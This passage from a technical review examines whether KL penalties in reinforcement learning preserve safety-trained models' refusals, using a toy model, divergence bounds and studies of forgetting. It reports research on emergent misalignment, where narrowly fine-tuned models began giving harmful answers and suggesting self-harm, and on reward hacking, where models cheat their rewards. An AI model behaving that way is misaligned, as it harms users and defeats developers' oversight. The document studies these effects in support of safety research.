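The formula for π* describes the exact optimum, but training may stop far from it. Step 3 of the derivation shows that a policy q scores β KL(q‖π*) below the best possible score, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states this as a standard fact. For a policy 10 nats from the optimum, the gap is 0.4 of the reward for a correct answer at β = 0.04, but only 0.001 at β = 0.0001, the value that Cho and colleagues used for their smaller models. In theory, even a tiny penalty puts the optimum at the reference for any prompt with a constant reward, but in practice it barely pushes the policy toward that optimum.

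The experiments suggest that the trained policies were far from the optimum. For the 32-billion-parameter model, β was 0.001, so the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. It would solve practically every training problem that the reference could solve even once in a billion attempts. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and their model gained less than a percentage point on MATH500. The test problems may not have been in the training set, but a model near the optimum would probably have improved more on problems similar to those it was trained on. Stopping early may well help safety, since a policy that has barely changed is less likely to have lost its refusals. But in that case, the theorems about the optimum don't explain why the measured losses were small.

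Cho and colleagues also take the similar harm scores of their GRPO and REINFORCE++ models as a sign that the two algorithms share an optimum. Vojnovic and Yun's analysis makes that doubtful for the original GRPO. The two models' harmfulness rates also differ clearly, unlike their harm scores.

The result also requires that the policy's distribution can be adjusted separately for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum for a general non-parametric policy class, meaning that any distribution is available for any prompt. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same assumption when it solves the whole objective one prompt at a time. Cho and colleagues meet this requirement by assuming that the available policies include π*. A language model, however, uses one set of parameters for all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues point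 out that those parameters may be unable to represent the ideal distribution.

Finally, the reference has to be safe, since invariance preserves its safety rate, whether high or low. Even a very safe reference offers little protection if the reward favours unsafe responses. Suppose the reference gives an unsafe response once in a million attempts, and that response earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the unsafe response 99.8% of the time.

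### Mathematics prompts and harmful requests

Each of Cho et al.'s theorems applies to one prompt at a time. For a mathematics problem, the safety score measures how safe the model's answers to that problem are. Nearly all of them are safe, whether right or wrong, so the covariance is close to zero and the predicted change in safety is negligible. This is true but not very useful, because unsafe answers to mathematics problems were not the concern.

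Applying the theorems to a harmful request requires the divergence on that request, which a penalty computed on mathematics problems doesn't measure. Rafailov and colleagues state their solution only for prompts in the training set, and Cho and colleagues likewise average the divergence over the training prompts in their proof. A policy could therefore comply with every harmful request and still incur zero penalty if it matched the reference on every mathematics problem. Developers can measure the divergence on harmful requests after training, but a measurement from one run doesn't guarantee anything about the next.

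The theorems would cover harmful requests if developers added such requests to the training set and gave every response to them a reward of zero. The penalty would then apply directly to refusals. But this changes the method, because developers would need a set of harmful prompts broad enough to represent the ones users will send.

In Cho and colleagues' measurements, the harmfulness rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell sharply in both runs. If the invariance result had applied to the test prompts, it would have ruled out this improvement as well as any loss. Training on mathematics changed the model's responses to requests that the objective never included, through the parameters that all prompts share.

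## Why can safety change on prompts the penalty never sees?

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its answer to a mathematics problem can also change its answers to harmful requests, where the KL penalty doesn't apply. The size of this side effect depends on how much the model's processing of the two kinds of prompt overlaps, and the training objective doesn't measure that overlap.

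### A model with two prompts

A toy model is enough to show the effect. One prompt is a mathematics problem, which the model gets right or wrong, and the other is a harmful request, which it refuses or fulfils. The model turns each prompt into a feature vector of length 1, φ_m for the mathematics problem and φ_h for the harmful request. A single weight vector w then sets both probabilities:

P(correct) = σ(w·φ_m) and P(refuse) = σ(w·φ_h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

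The number inside σ is the logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose the inner product φ_m·φ_h is −0.6, so moving w in the direction that helps with mathematics also lowers the refusal logit. The reference model solves the problem 20% of the time (a logit of −1.39) and refuses the request 95% of the time (a logit of 2.94).

Now train on the mathematics problem alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a KL penalty with β = 0.25.

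1. The reward and the penalty both depend on w only through w·φ_m, so every gradient step moves w along φ_m.
2. Training settles where the mathematics logit has risen by 1/β = 4, the value that the closed-form optimum prescribes. The success rate rises from 20% to 93%.
3. Because φ_m has length 1, the total change in w is 4φ_m.
4. The refusal logit changes by 4 × (−0.6) = −2.4, from 2.94 to 0.54. The refusal rate falls from 95% to 63%.

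This policy is exactly optimal on the mathematics problem. If each prompt had its own adjustable distribution, reaching the same optimum would have left refusal at 95%. The policy diverges from the reference by 1.27 nats on the mathematics problem and 0.48 nats on the harmful request, but the objective includes only the first divergence.

A stronger penalty does protect refusal in this example, but only by holding back the mathematics.

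| β | Rise in mathematics logit | Correct | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 64.9% | 85.1% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 93.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.98% | 4.5% |

Adding 6.25φ_m + 3.75φ_h to w instead would also raise the mathematics logit by 4, but would leave the refusal logit unchanged. This policy gives the same answers to the mathematics problem, so it receives the same reward and penalty. But nothing steers training toward this solution, because φ_h never appears in the objective. It also requires a larger change in the weights, of length 5 instead of 4.

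The effect on refusal depends on the sign of the inner product as much as on its size. At +0.6, the same training would raise refusal to 99.5%, and at zero it would not change refusal. A positive inner product could explain why mathematics training made Qwen2.5-Math-7B less harmful in the experiments by Cho and colleagues.

The inner product of −0.6 is only an illustration. In a real network, it corresponds to the overlap between the gradients for mathematics and refusal, which varies across prompts and changes during training. If this overlap is usually close to zero, mathematics training will have little effect on refusal with or without a penalty, which would fit the small safety losses measured after RLVR.

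### Directions the penalty barely resists

For small updates, the toy model's blind spot has a general form. In an appendix on what KL regularisation can establish, Latif and colleagues expand the divergence around the reference. If u is the total change in the weights, the average divergence on the training prompts is approximately

½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The expansion has no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when u = 0. To build F, take the gradient of the log probability of a response, multiply it by its own transpose, and average over the training prompts and the reference's responses to them. The product uᵀFu is then the average squared amount by which u changes those log probabilities, to a first approximation.

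A weight change that barely alters the responses to training prompts therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if it greatly changes the responses to other prompts. Latif and colleagues write that large movements in directions to which F gives little weight add little KL. In the toy model, moving w by 5 units at right angles to φ_m leaves the mathematics answers exactly as they were, so the penalty is zero at any β. Since φ_h is not parallel to φ_m, the same move can lower the refusal logit by 4 and cut refusal from 95% to 26%.

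The penalty doesn't resist movement along the free direction, but the mathematics reward doesn't drive the weights along it either. Something else would have to, such as noise in the updates or another task in the training mixture. Directions that raise the reward and lower refusal together, like φ_m in the worked example, are more worrying. The penalty does resist movement along these, but in proportion to the change on mathematics, regardless of how much refusal changes.

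### What a measured divergence guarantees

If developers do measure the divergence on harmful requests, they can bound the change in safety on those requests. Let a judge give each response a label between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe), and let κ be the average divergence in nats. Latif and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that

|change in unsafe rate| ≤ √(κ/2).

The proof starts with a single prompt, where Pinsker's inequality limits how much probability can move between responses. The average label can't change by more than that amount. The limit still holds after averaging over prompts, because the average of the square roots of the KL divergences is never larger than the square root of their average.

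A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a change of √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The bound guarantees a change of at most one point only if the divergence is 0.0002 nats or less. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and rules out nothing. In the toy model, the divergence of 0.48 nats on the harmful request allows a change of 49 points, and the actual change was 32 points.

These figures refer to the divergence of whole responses, because the judge labels whole responses. Training logs often report an average per token, which looks far more reassuring because it is much smaller. In a GRPO run by Latif and colleagues, the logged value stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Using that value directly in the formula would give a limit of about three percentage points on the change. But the responses averaged roughly 750 to 800 tokens, so the divergence of a whole response could be about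 1.5 nats, which allows a change of about 85 points. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers sampled responses at a lower temperature than they used to calculate the probabilities.

The bound also applies only to the prompts and context used to measure the divergence. The same GRPO run did train on harmful requests, to make VibeThinker-3B safer, but every training prompt carried a system message telling the model to refuse them. Users of an open model may not include that message. A bound for ordinary chat would need a divergence measured there, so Latif and colleagues conclude that their small logged values don't limit how much the unsafe rate can change in ordinary chat.

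In that run, the unsafe rate in ordinary chat hardly changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%. Performance on mathematics, which the training prompts didn't cover, may have declined. Correct answers on a 200-problem test fell from 186 to 176, a drop that narrowly misses significance at the 5% level (p = 0.052). The trained model failed 16 problems that the original had solved, and on 14 of them it gave no final answer. If the drop is real, training on safety prompts changed behaviour on mathematics, which is the reverse of capability training changing safety behaviour.

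*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for task performance in models that learn one task after another. It bounds the loss on an earlier task by the divergence on that task, measured on text generated by the old policy. According to the paper, regularising on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Mathematics problems and requests for malware are unlikely to be close enough.

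### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a striking example of training that changes a model's behaviour on prompts far from the training prompts. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with code containing hidden vulnerabilities. The models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. One suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question, and others expressed racist and sexist views.

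The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o, but later researchers produced it in models with only half a billion parameters. The training data don't have to be malicious. According to Kaczér and colleagues, examples of harmless reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic preferences have triggered the effect. It can also occur in reinforcement learning, although most of the experiments use SFT.

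A model could learn at least two lessons from the coding examples. It could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to be harmful in general. Both lessons produce the same answers to the training prompts, so the training loss is the same for both. Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why models tend to learn the general lesson. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of that work, general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

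The toy model has the same structure. The update that also damaged refusal had length 4, while the one that left refusal intact had length 5. Gradient training found the shorter one because the second prompt played no part in training. The comparison is loose because a real network has many more ways to fit its training data, but it shows how a smaller change in the weights can affect behaviour more widely.

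Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could suppress emergent misalignment, but that misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty. The summary by Kaczér and colleagues does not specify which prompts the penalty covered. This matters because the narrow and general lessons give the same answers on the training prompts, so a penalty can favour the narrow one only if it covers unrelated prompts, where the general lesson alone changes the answers. If Soligo and colleagues used unrelated prompts, their result supports measuring divergence where safety matters, but it is little evidence about a penalty confined to the training task.

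Kaczér and colleagues computed their penalty on the training data. It prevented emergent misalignment but also stopped the models from learning the narrow behaviour. In the first row of the toy table, a strong penalty likewise preserves refusal by limiting the whole update. So a penalty on the training prompts can preserve safety on other prompts, but it does so by restricting learning. It can't separate the part of an update that damages safety from the part that teaches the task.

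Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for direct signs that training prompts and unrelated prompts change together by recording internal activations for both before and after narrow fine-tuning. The activations moved in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap. At the last token of each prompt, activations that had overlapped more before training also tended to shift more similarly. The toy model predicts roughly this, with the overlap between activations in place of the inner product. The evidence is correlational and comes from SFT with small adapters (LoRA), not full reinforcement learning.

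The same researchers tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the learning rate schedule, but this was not enough. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under two families of schedules. At the same training loss, no run was clearly better aligned than another. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. A different optimiser or a larger search might still find a narrow solution.

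Emergent misalignment is limited evidence about mathematics training, because the standard datasets contain bad advice or insecure code, whereas a mathematics verifier rewards correct answers. But harmless data may have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the highest-voted chemistry answers from Stack Exchange and found some broad misalignment, though less than with the most downvoted answers.

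The phenomenon may also be less robust than early reports implied. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the content, they could move models back and forth between misalignment and alignment repeatedly. These experiments show that narrow training can change behaviour on prompts unlike the training data, but they don't provide an estimate of how often capability RL will do so.

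### Evidence that divergence on the new task predicts forgetting

There is also good evidence that divergence on the training task is informative about other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget after SFT and after GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a different model on a robotics task. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings so they could compare runs with the same success on the new task. The GRPO runs used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty.

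Six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, instruction following, coding and truthfulness measured forgetting in the language models. RL improved performance on the new task while leaving the benchmark scores nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting, and on mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark performance.

They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. Full training runs on language models were too expensive to repeat enough times, so they used a small image classifier. They taught it to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing, taking about 500 measurements per training method. The R² values below give the share of the variation in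 forgetting that each quantity accounted for.

| Quantity | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, forward | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, reverse | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The forward divergence averages over the reference's responses, and the reverse divergence, which the KL penalty uses, averages over the policy's own. The difference hardly matters in the classifier. The forward divergence gave a weaker but still substantial R² of 0.71 for the language models.

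An intervention by Shenfeld and colleagues supports the correlation. They calculated the set of correct labels that would keep the classifier as close as possible to its starting point, then trained on those labels by SFT. The resulting model forgot even less than the RL models. This suggests that RL causes little forgetting because it moves the model only a short distance, and that SFT can cause as little when its data require equally little movement. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also supports this explanation, since SFT on responses collected during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than the GRPO run itself.

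### Why RL stays close without a penalty

RL trains on the model's own responses, which appears to keep the model close to its starting point. RL also learns from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two features separately. On the chemistry task, a method that learned only from the model's own correct responses behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from right and wrong responses written by other models behaved like SFT.

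Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of the claim. Keeping only the correct responses from a set of samples gives the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among all distributions that are always correct. The penalised optimum approaches this same distribution as β shrinks towards zero. Repeatedly sampling, filtering and refitting the model then leads to the closest perfectly successful policy that the model can represent. The theorem assumes a family of policies with a convenient geometric structure, which neural networks generally lack, and Shenfeld and colleagues present it as an explanation of a tendency. If RL already tends strongly to stay close to the original model, a small explicit penalty may add little.

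The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference between SFT and RL by the direction of KL divergence each minimises. SFT minimises a divergence averaged over the target data, so the model has to cover everything in those data, while RL minimises one averaged over the model's own samples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the RL case in a simplified model where old and new behaviour are two separate clusters of responses. It finds that learning the new cluster disturbs the old one only through their overlap, and that this effect is exponentially small when the clusters are far apart. But the target distribution in this model includes the old behaviour in the right proportion, and capability RL has no such target for refusals.

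### How far the forgetting law extends

The toy model shows how these findings can coexist with the lack of a guarantee. If all runs train on the same mathematics problem, they all move along φ_m and differ only in distance. Refusal then falls along a perfect curve as divergence on mathematics grows. But the curve holds only for that pair of prompts. At a divergence of 1.27 nats on the mathematics problem, refusal falls to 63% if the inner product is −0.6 but rises to 99.5% if it is +0.6. Developers could calibrate such a curve on past runs, but they would have to recalibrate it for a new training task.

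Tests in other settings suggest that the law depends on the task. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it while teaching new facts to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On one dataset, larger divergence on the training data was moderately correlated with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics. On a second, biomedical dataset, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six trained models, so these results can't refute the law, but they are a reason not to assume it holds.

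*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two training methods moved a model almost the same distance, with drift scores of 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. A model trained with RL had a similar drift score and lost almost none of its earlier performance. The drift score was the maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between two distributions, so this isn't a direct test of KL divergence. But it shows that updates of the same measured size can do different amounts of damage.

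The advantage of learning from the model's own responses may not hold in general either. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns to match a stronger one, and found no consistent difference in forgetting between training on the model's own responses and on others. The learning rate affected forgetting much more. Distillation is not RL, but some comparisons between RL and SFT may also partly reflect the size of the updates.

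Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the law on refusal, and none of their six benchmarks contains harmful requests. The closest to a safety test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but the published law describes forgetting in general and does not treat truthfulness separately. They also say they have no mechanistic explanation of why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts earlier knowledge, and that the relationship is unknown for the largest models.

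Qwen2.5 lost more of its refusal behavior after SFT than after RLVR, which is consistent with the law, but nobody matched those runs for success on the new task as Shenfeld and colleagues did with theirs. A direct test would measure refusal on harmful requests across a sweep of models like theirs and plot it against the divergence on the training task. If the toy model's behavior carries over, each training task would have its own curve, and some curves might slope the other way.

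## Does adding the penalty preserve safety in experiments, and what does it cost?

A KL penalty can preserve safe behaviour on prompts far from the training data. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, it removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment that narrow fine-tuning otherwise caused. But those experiments used supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, and there is much less evidence from capability RL. Depending on the task, the penalty's effect on learning ranged from no harm to a complete failure to learn.

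### The emergent misalignment experiments

Kaczér and colleagues studied how a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could stop emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four datasets. One contains Python code with hidden vulnerabilities, and the others contain subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In each run, they trained small LoRA adapters for one pass over 5,400 examples.

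They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training data. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked the models 30 held-out questions from each dataset to test whether the models had learned the narrow behaviour in the training data. The aim was to stop that behaviour from spreading without blocking learning, so an ideal method would keep misalignment low on the general questions without reducing it on the narrow ones.

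The KL penalty was an extra term in the SFT loss, with a coefficient λ of 0.1. It measured divergence from the original model on the training answers, whereas the penalty in RL measures it on responses the policy generates. The coefficient also isn't comparable to a β of 0.1 in RL, because it weights divergence against a text-prediction loss rather than a reward.

The study compared the penalty with several other methods:

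- Feature-space distance penalises changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities.
- Persona vectors add a direction associated with evil behaviour to the activations during training. The weights then have less need to move in that direction to fit the data.
- Inoculation prompting works similarly through text. During training, the system prompt tells the model that it is an evil assistant.
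- Interleaving mixes in ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, equal to 5% of the training data.
- Interleaving++ selects those examples. It favours answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and it leaves out refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses to the general questions for the 7-billion-parameter model.

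| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Feature-space distance | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 |
| Persona vectors | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 |
| Interleaving | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

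The KL penalty reduced misalignment by 90% to 92% on all four datasets. Persona vectors and Interleaving++ did slightly better on each, but every score comes from a single run. The paper also gives two figures for the KL penalty on legal advice at the same setting, 2.21% and 2.96%, so differences of less than a percentage point are weak evidence that one method is better. Penalizing feature-space distance had almost no effect at any coefficient from 0.01 to 1, which shows that a penalty on change doesn't automatically protect safety.

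The larger model became more misaligned without protection, reaching 40.83% on both legal and security advice. The KL penalty reduced those rates to 5.83% and 2.92%, respectively, and the medical rate from 35.42% to 2.50%. At this size, the penalty beat Interleaving++ on all four datasets except legal advice. Interleaving caught up when the researchers added more data. With 50% extra data, even the unselected version reduced misalignment to between 0.46% and 1.67%.

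The penalty also kept the models coherent. The 7-billion-parameter model gave incoherent answers to at most 2.25% of the general questions with the penalty, compared with 11% to 23% without protection and 11% to 15% with Interleaving++.

### How much narrow learning survives

On held-out questions from the training domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by between 31% and 62%. For code, the misalignment rate fell from 51.60% to 25.69%. Interleaving++ left these rates almost unchanged. The training data taught harmful behavior, such as giving bad legal advice, but the reductions under the penalty also show how much it interferes with learning whatever the data teach.

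The amount of interference depends on the penalty coefficient. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned responses for two of the datasets at different coefficients.

| λ | Code, general | Code, narrow | Legal, general | Legal, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 |
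| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

With code, a weak penalty (λ = 0.03) removed 87% of the general misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. On medical advice, the same setting halved general misalignment without reducing the narrow behaviour. These results are better than the toy model with two prompts would predict, because in that model the damage to refusal depends entirely on how far the mathematics answers move. A possible explanation is that unpenalised training keeps changing the model after it has learned the narrow behaviour, and a weak penalty mainly removes that extra change.

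The penalty worked less well on the legal advice dataset. Most of the general misalignment remained at λ = 0.03, and the setting that removed it also removed more than half of the narrow behaviour. A developer would therefore have to tune λ for each dataset, which requires a test that can detect the unwanted behaviour.

### Harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty hurts performance on two harmless tasks. They made the first, operator swap, deliberately awkward. The model simplifies arithmetic expressions in which the symbols may have new meanings. In the first of three altered versions, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. The second task was question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The scores below are percentages of exact matches, again from single runs.

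| Method | Ordinary operators | Altered operators (three versions) | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 40.8 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| SFT without protection | 37.0 | 30.0 to 37.7 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 48.2 | 0 to 1 | 44.6 |
| Feature-space distance | 36.0 | 29.4 to 37.7 | 39.5 |
| Persona vectors | 36.8 | 31.8 to 39.2 | 48.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35.9 | 33.9 to 38.4 | 43.0 |
| Interleaving++ | 37.1 | 32.5 to 38.5 | 40.3 |

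With the penalty, the model learned none of the altered operators, although it did better than the other models at ordinary arithmetic. It learned Faroese question answering slightly better than the unprotected model. The results probably differ because the altered operators contradict the original model more strongly. The original model assigns almost all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so the penalty for answering 8 is very large. The Faroese answers are phrases from a passage in the prompt, and the original model already copies phrases readily. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would reduce performance on real tasks.

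The operator result probably overstates how much the penalty limits learning in RL. SFT can push a model towards an answer it would never produce, but RL can only reinforce answers the model samples. With rewards of 0 or 1, the optimal policy gives a new correct answer more than half the time if the reference's odds of giving it exceed e^(−1/β). At β = 0.1, that is about one response in 22,000. An answer rarer than that would seldom turn up during training, so the penalty rules out little that RL could have learned without it.

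### The cost in reinforcement learning

Real training runs don't reach the optimum, and a strong penalty reduces their capability gains more than the formula implies. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 elementary mathematics problems from GSM8K, using three random seeds per setting.

| Setting | Accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No RL | 66.33% |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 90.66% |
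| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.66% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, β = 1.0 | 61.3% |

The three-point loss at β = 0.1 could be chance, since it is about the size of the variation between seeds without a penalty and the test had only 100 problems. The losses at higher values are too large to be chance. At β = 1.0, the model ended up less accurate than before training, and its average reward fell from 6.49 to 6.04. This can't be the optimum of the penalized objective, because an unchanged policy would have kept the higher reward and had no penalty. Judging by performance on new problems, the strong penalty must have disrupted training itself.

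*Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a similar disruption at a much lower coefficient. At β = 0.04, the original GRPO default, the model's responses suddenly became long and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, then returned to normal. At β = 0.001, training was stable, and the model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four tests and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. The penalty usually stabilises training, so this may be a quirk of one run.

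The very small KL coefficients (β) common in reasoning work reduce performance only slightly. *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of GRPO, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 77.2% with no penalty, 76.8% at β = 0.0005 and 76.3% at β = 0.001. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.5%. The penalty barely affected how many problems the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

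*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking, found that raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in one setting. It also stopped training from making the model cheat less. The paper concludes that "KL is not a free defense" because it ties the model to the reference's mix of honest and dishonest ways to earn the reward. The penalty helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise have produced.

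*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied the KL penalty weight β in a summarisation task and found that higher values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced its exploration. The penalty controls how far the policy moves, whereas the paper's own method blocks particular updates where the reward model is unreliable. This method achieved the highest peak reward, at a moderate distance from the reference.

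Interleaving, which places batches of ordinary SFT examples between the RL batches, did not reduce accuracy in the GSM8K experiment. Accuracy was 91.3% with 5% extra data and 93.66% with 20%. Persona vectors gave the strongest protection in the 7-billion-parameter SFT experiments, but under RL they prevented the model from learning, and at the higher setting they reduced accuracy to 38.33%. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether interleaving or the KL penalty would have protected safety there.

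### Refusals at different penalty strengths

A direct test of anchoring would be to train a safety-trained model on a capability task at several values of β, including zero, and count its refusals after each run. Cho and colleagues never varied β, so their experiments don't test anchoring directly.

*Retaining by Doing* compares GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0). It trains Llama and Qwen models separately on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. It measures forgetting as the average drop in performance across tasks the model didn't train on, including two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. The paper concludes that RL causes little forgetting mainly because the model trains on its own responses, not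 because of the penalty.

This is evidence against a large benefit from the penalty, but the average could hide a change in refusals because only two of its five tasks test safety. If both safety scores fell by ten points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only four, and a gain in mathematics could offset that. There was also so little forgetting in these runs that the penalty had almost nothing to prevent. With the penalty on, the average loss for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was at most 0.2 points on any of the three training tasks.

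The same paper shows that a coefficient of 0.05 constrains a policy only loosely. After training on Countdown with the penalty, a small Qwen model had a divergence of 34.9 from its starting point, and a small Llama model had one of 70.6. These figures average over the starting model's responses, whereas the penalty averages over the trained policy's. The divergence used in the penalty has a limit that depends on β. With rewards of 0 or 1, a policy can gain at most 1 in reward, so any policy that scores better than the reference under the penalised objective has a divergence of at most 1/β nats. That allows 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful limit on the change in safety once the divergence reaches 2 nats, so the penalty alone could guarantee one only if β were above 0.5, and then only on the training prompts.

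*Safety Instincts* (2025) varied β and measured safety, but its RL was meant to improve safety. The method rewards confident responses so that a model learns to resist attempts to elicit harmful answers. At β = 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its scores fell by 5.6 points on the reasoning benchmark BBH and 3.7 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval. At β = 0.005, it resisted 98.3% and had the best general capabilities of the settings tested. At β = 0.01, it resisted only 93.6%.

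In these results, the reward improved refusal and the penalty protected reasoning and coding, which weren't part of the reward. Anchoring for safety reverses these roles, using the penalty to protect refusal while the reward improves capabilities. The results are some of the better evidence that a penalty on the training prompts can protect other behaviour during RL, and the penalty lowered resistance to attacks by only 1.4 points. But the benefit may not extend to mathematics training. Safety training that goes too far can make a model refuse harmless questions, which would directly lower its benchmark scores, while mathematics training has no equally obvious way of damaging refusal.

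A penalty can also reduce safety if developers apply it too strongly during safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains models so that their safety survives later fine-tuning. Among settings that kept the models helpful, a weaker penalty (smaller β) gave safer models after that fine-tuning. A developer might therefore want a weak penalty during safety training and a stronger one afterwards.

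### Why many reasoning recipes omit the penalty

DAPO, an influential GRPO recipe from 2025, sets the KL penalty to zero, and many later recipes for reasoning models do the same. One reason is that a policy has little to exploit when a mathematics checker provides the reward. Another is that developers want the model to change a great deal, from giving short answers to working through long chains of reasoning, and the penalty discourages every departure from the old style.

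*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument, proving that any limit on how far a model's language may drift during RLVR also limits the highest expected reward the model can reach. The paper suggests that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. If so, a constraint hinders learning most on the tasks that developers most want the model to learn. The proof concerns language drift, not KL divergence, so it doesn't show how much a particular β would reduce reward.

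Computational overhead is a smaller concern. Computing the penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every response, which normally means running a second model. Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA, so they could get these probabilities from the same model by switching off the adapter, and the overhead was negligible.

DAPO's success is weak evidence that the penalty was harmful, because besides removing the penalty, DAPO changed how updates are clipped and which prompts enter each batch. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) notes that DAPO reported beating an earlier DeepSeek model on AIME in half the training steps, while a plain GRPO baseline scored far lower. The comparison in *AGPO*, which changed only the penalty coefficient β, found that removing the penalty improved scores by about one point.

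Training without a KL penalty can still protect safety through its data and reward. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero and trains on about 3,900 safety-related prompts and 3,000 mathematics problems. The reward favours safe answers to harmful requests and penalises refusals of harmless ones. The researchers started from distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with limited safety training, so a KL penalty would have pulled the policy back towards behaviour they wanted to remove.

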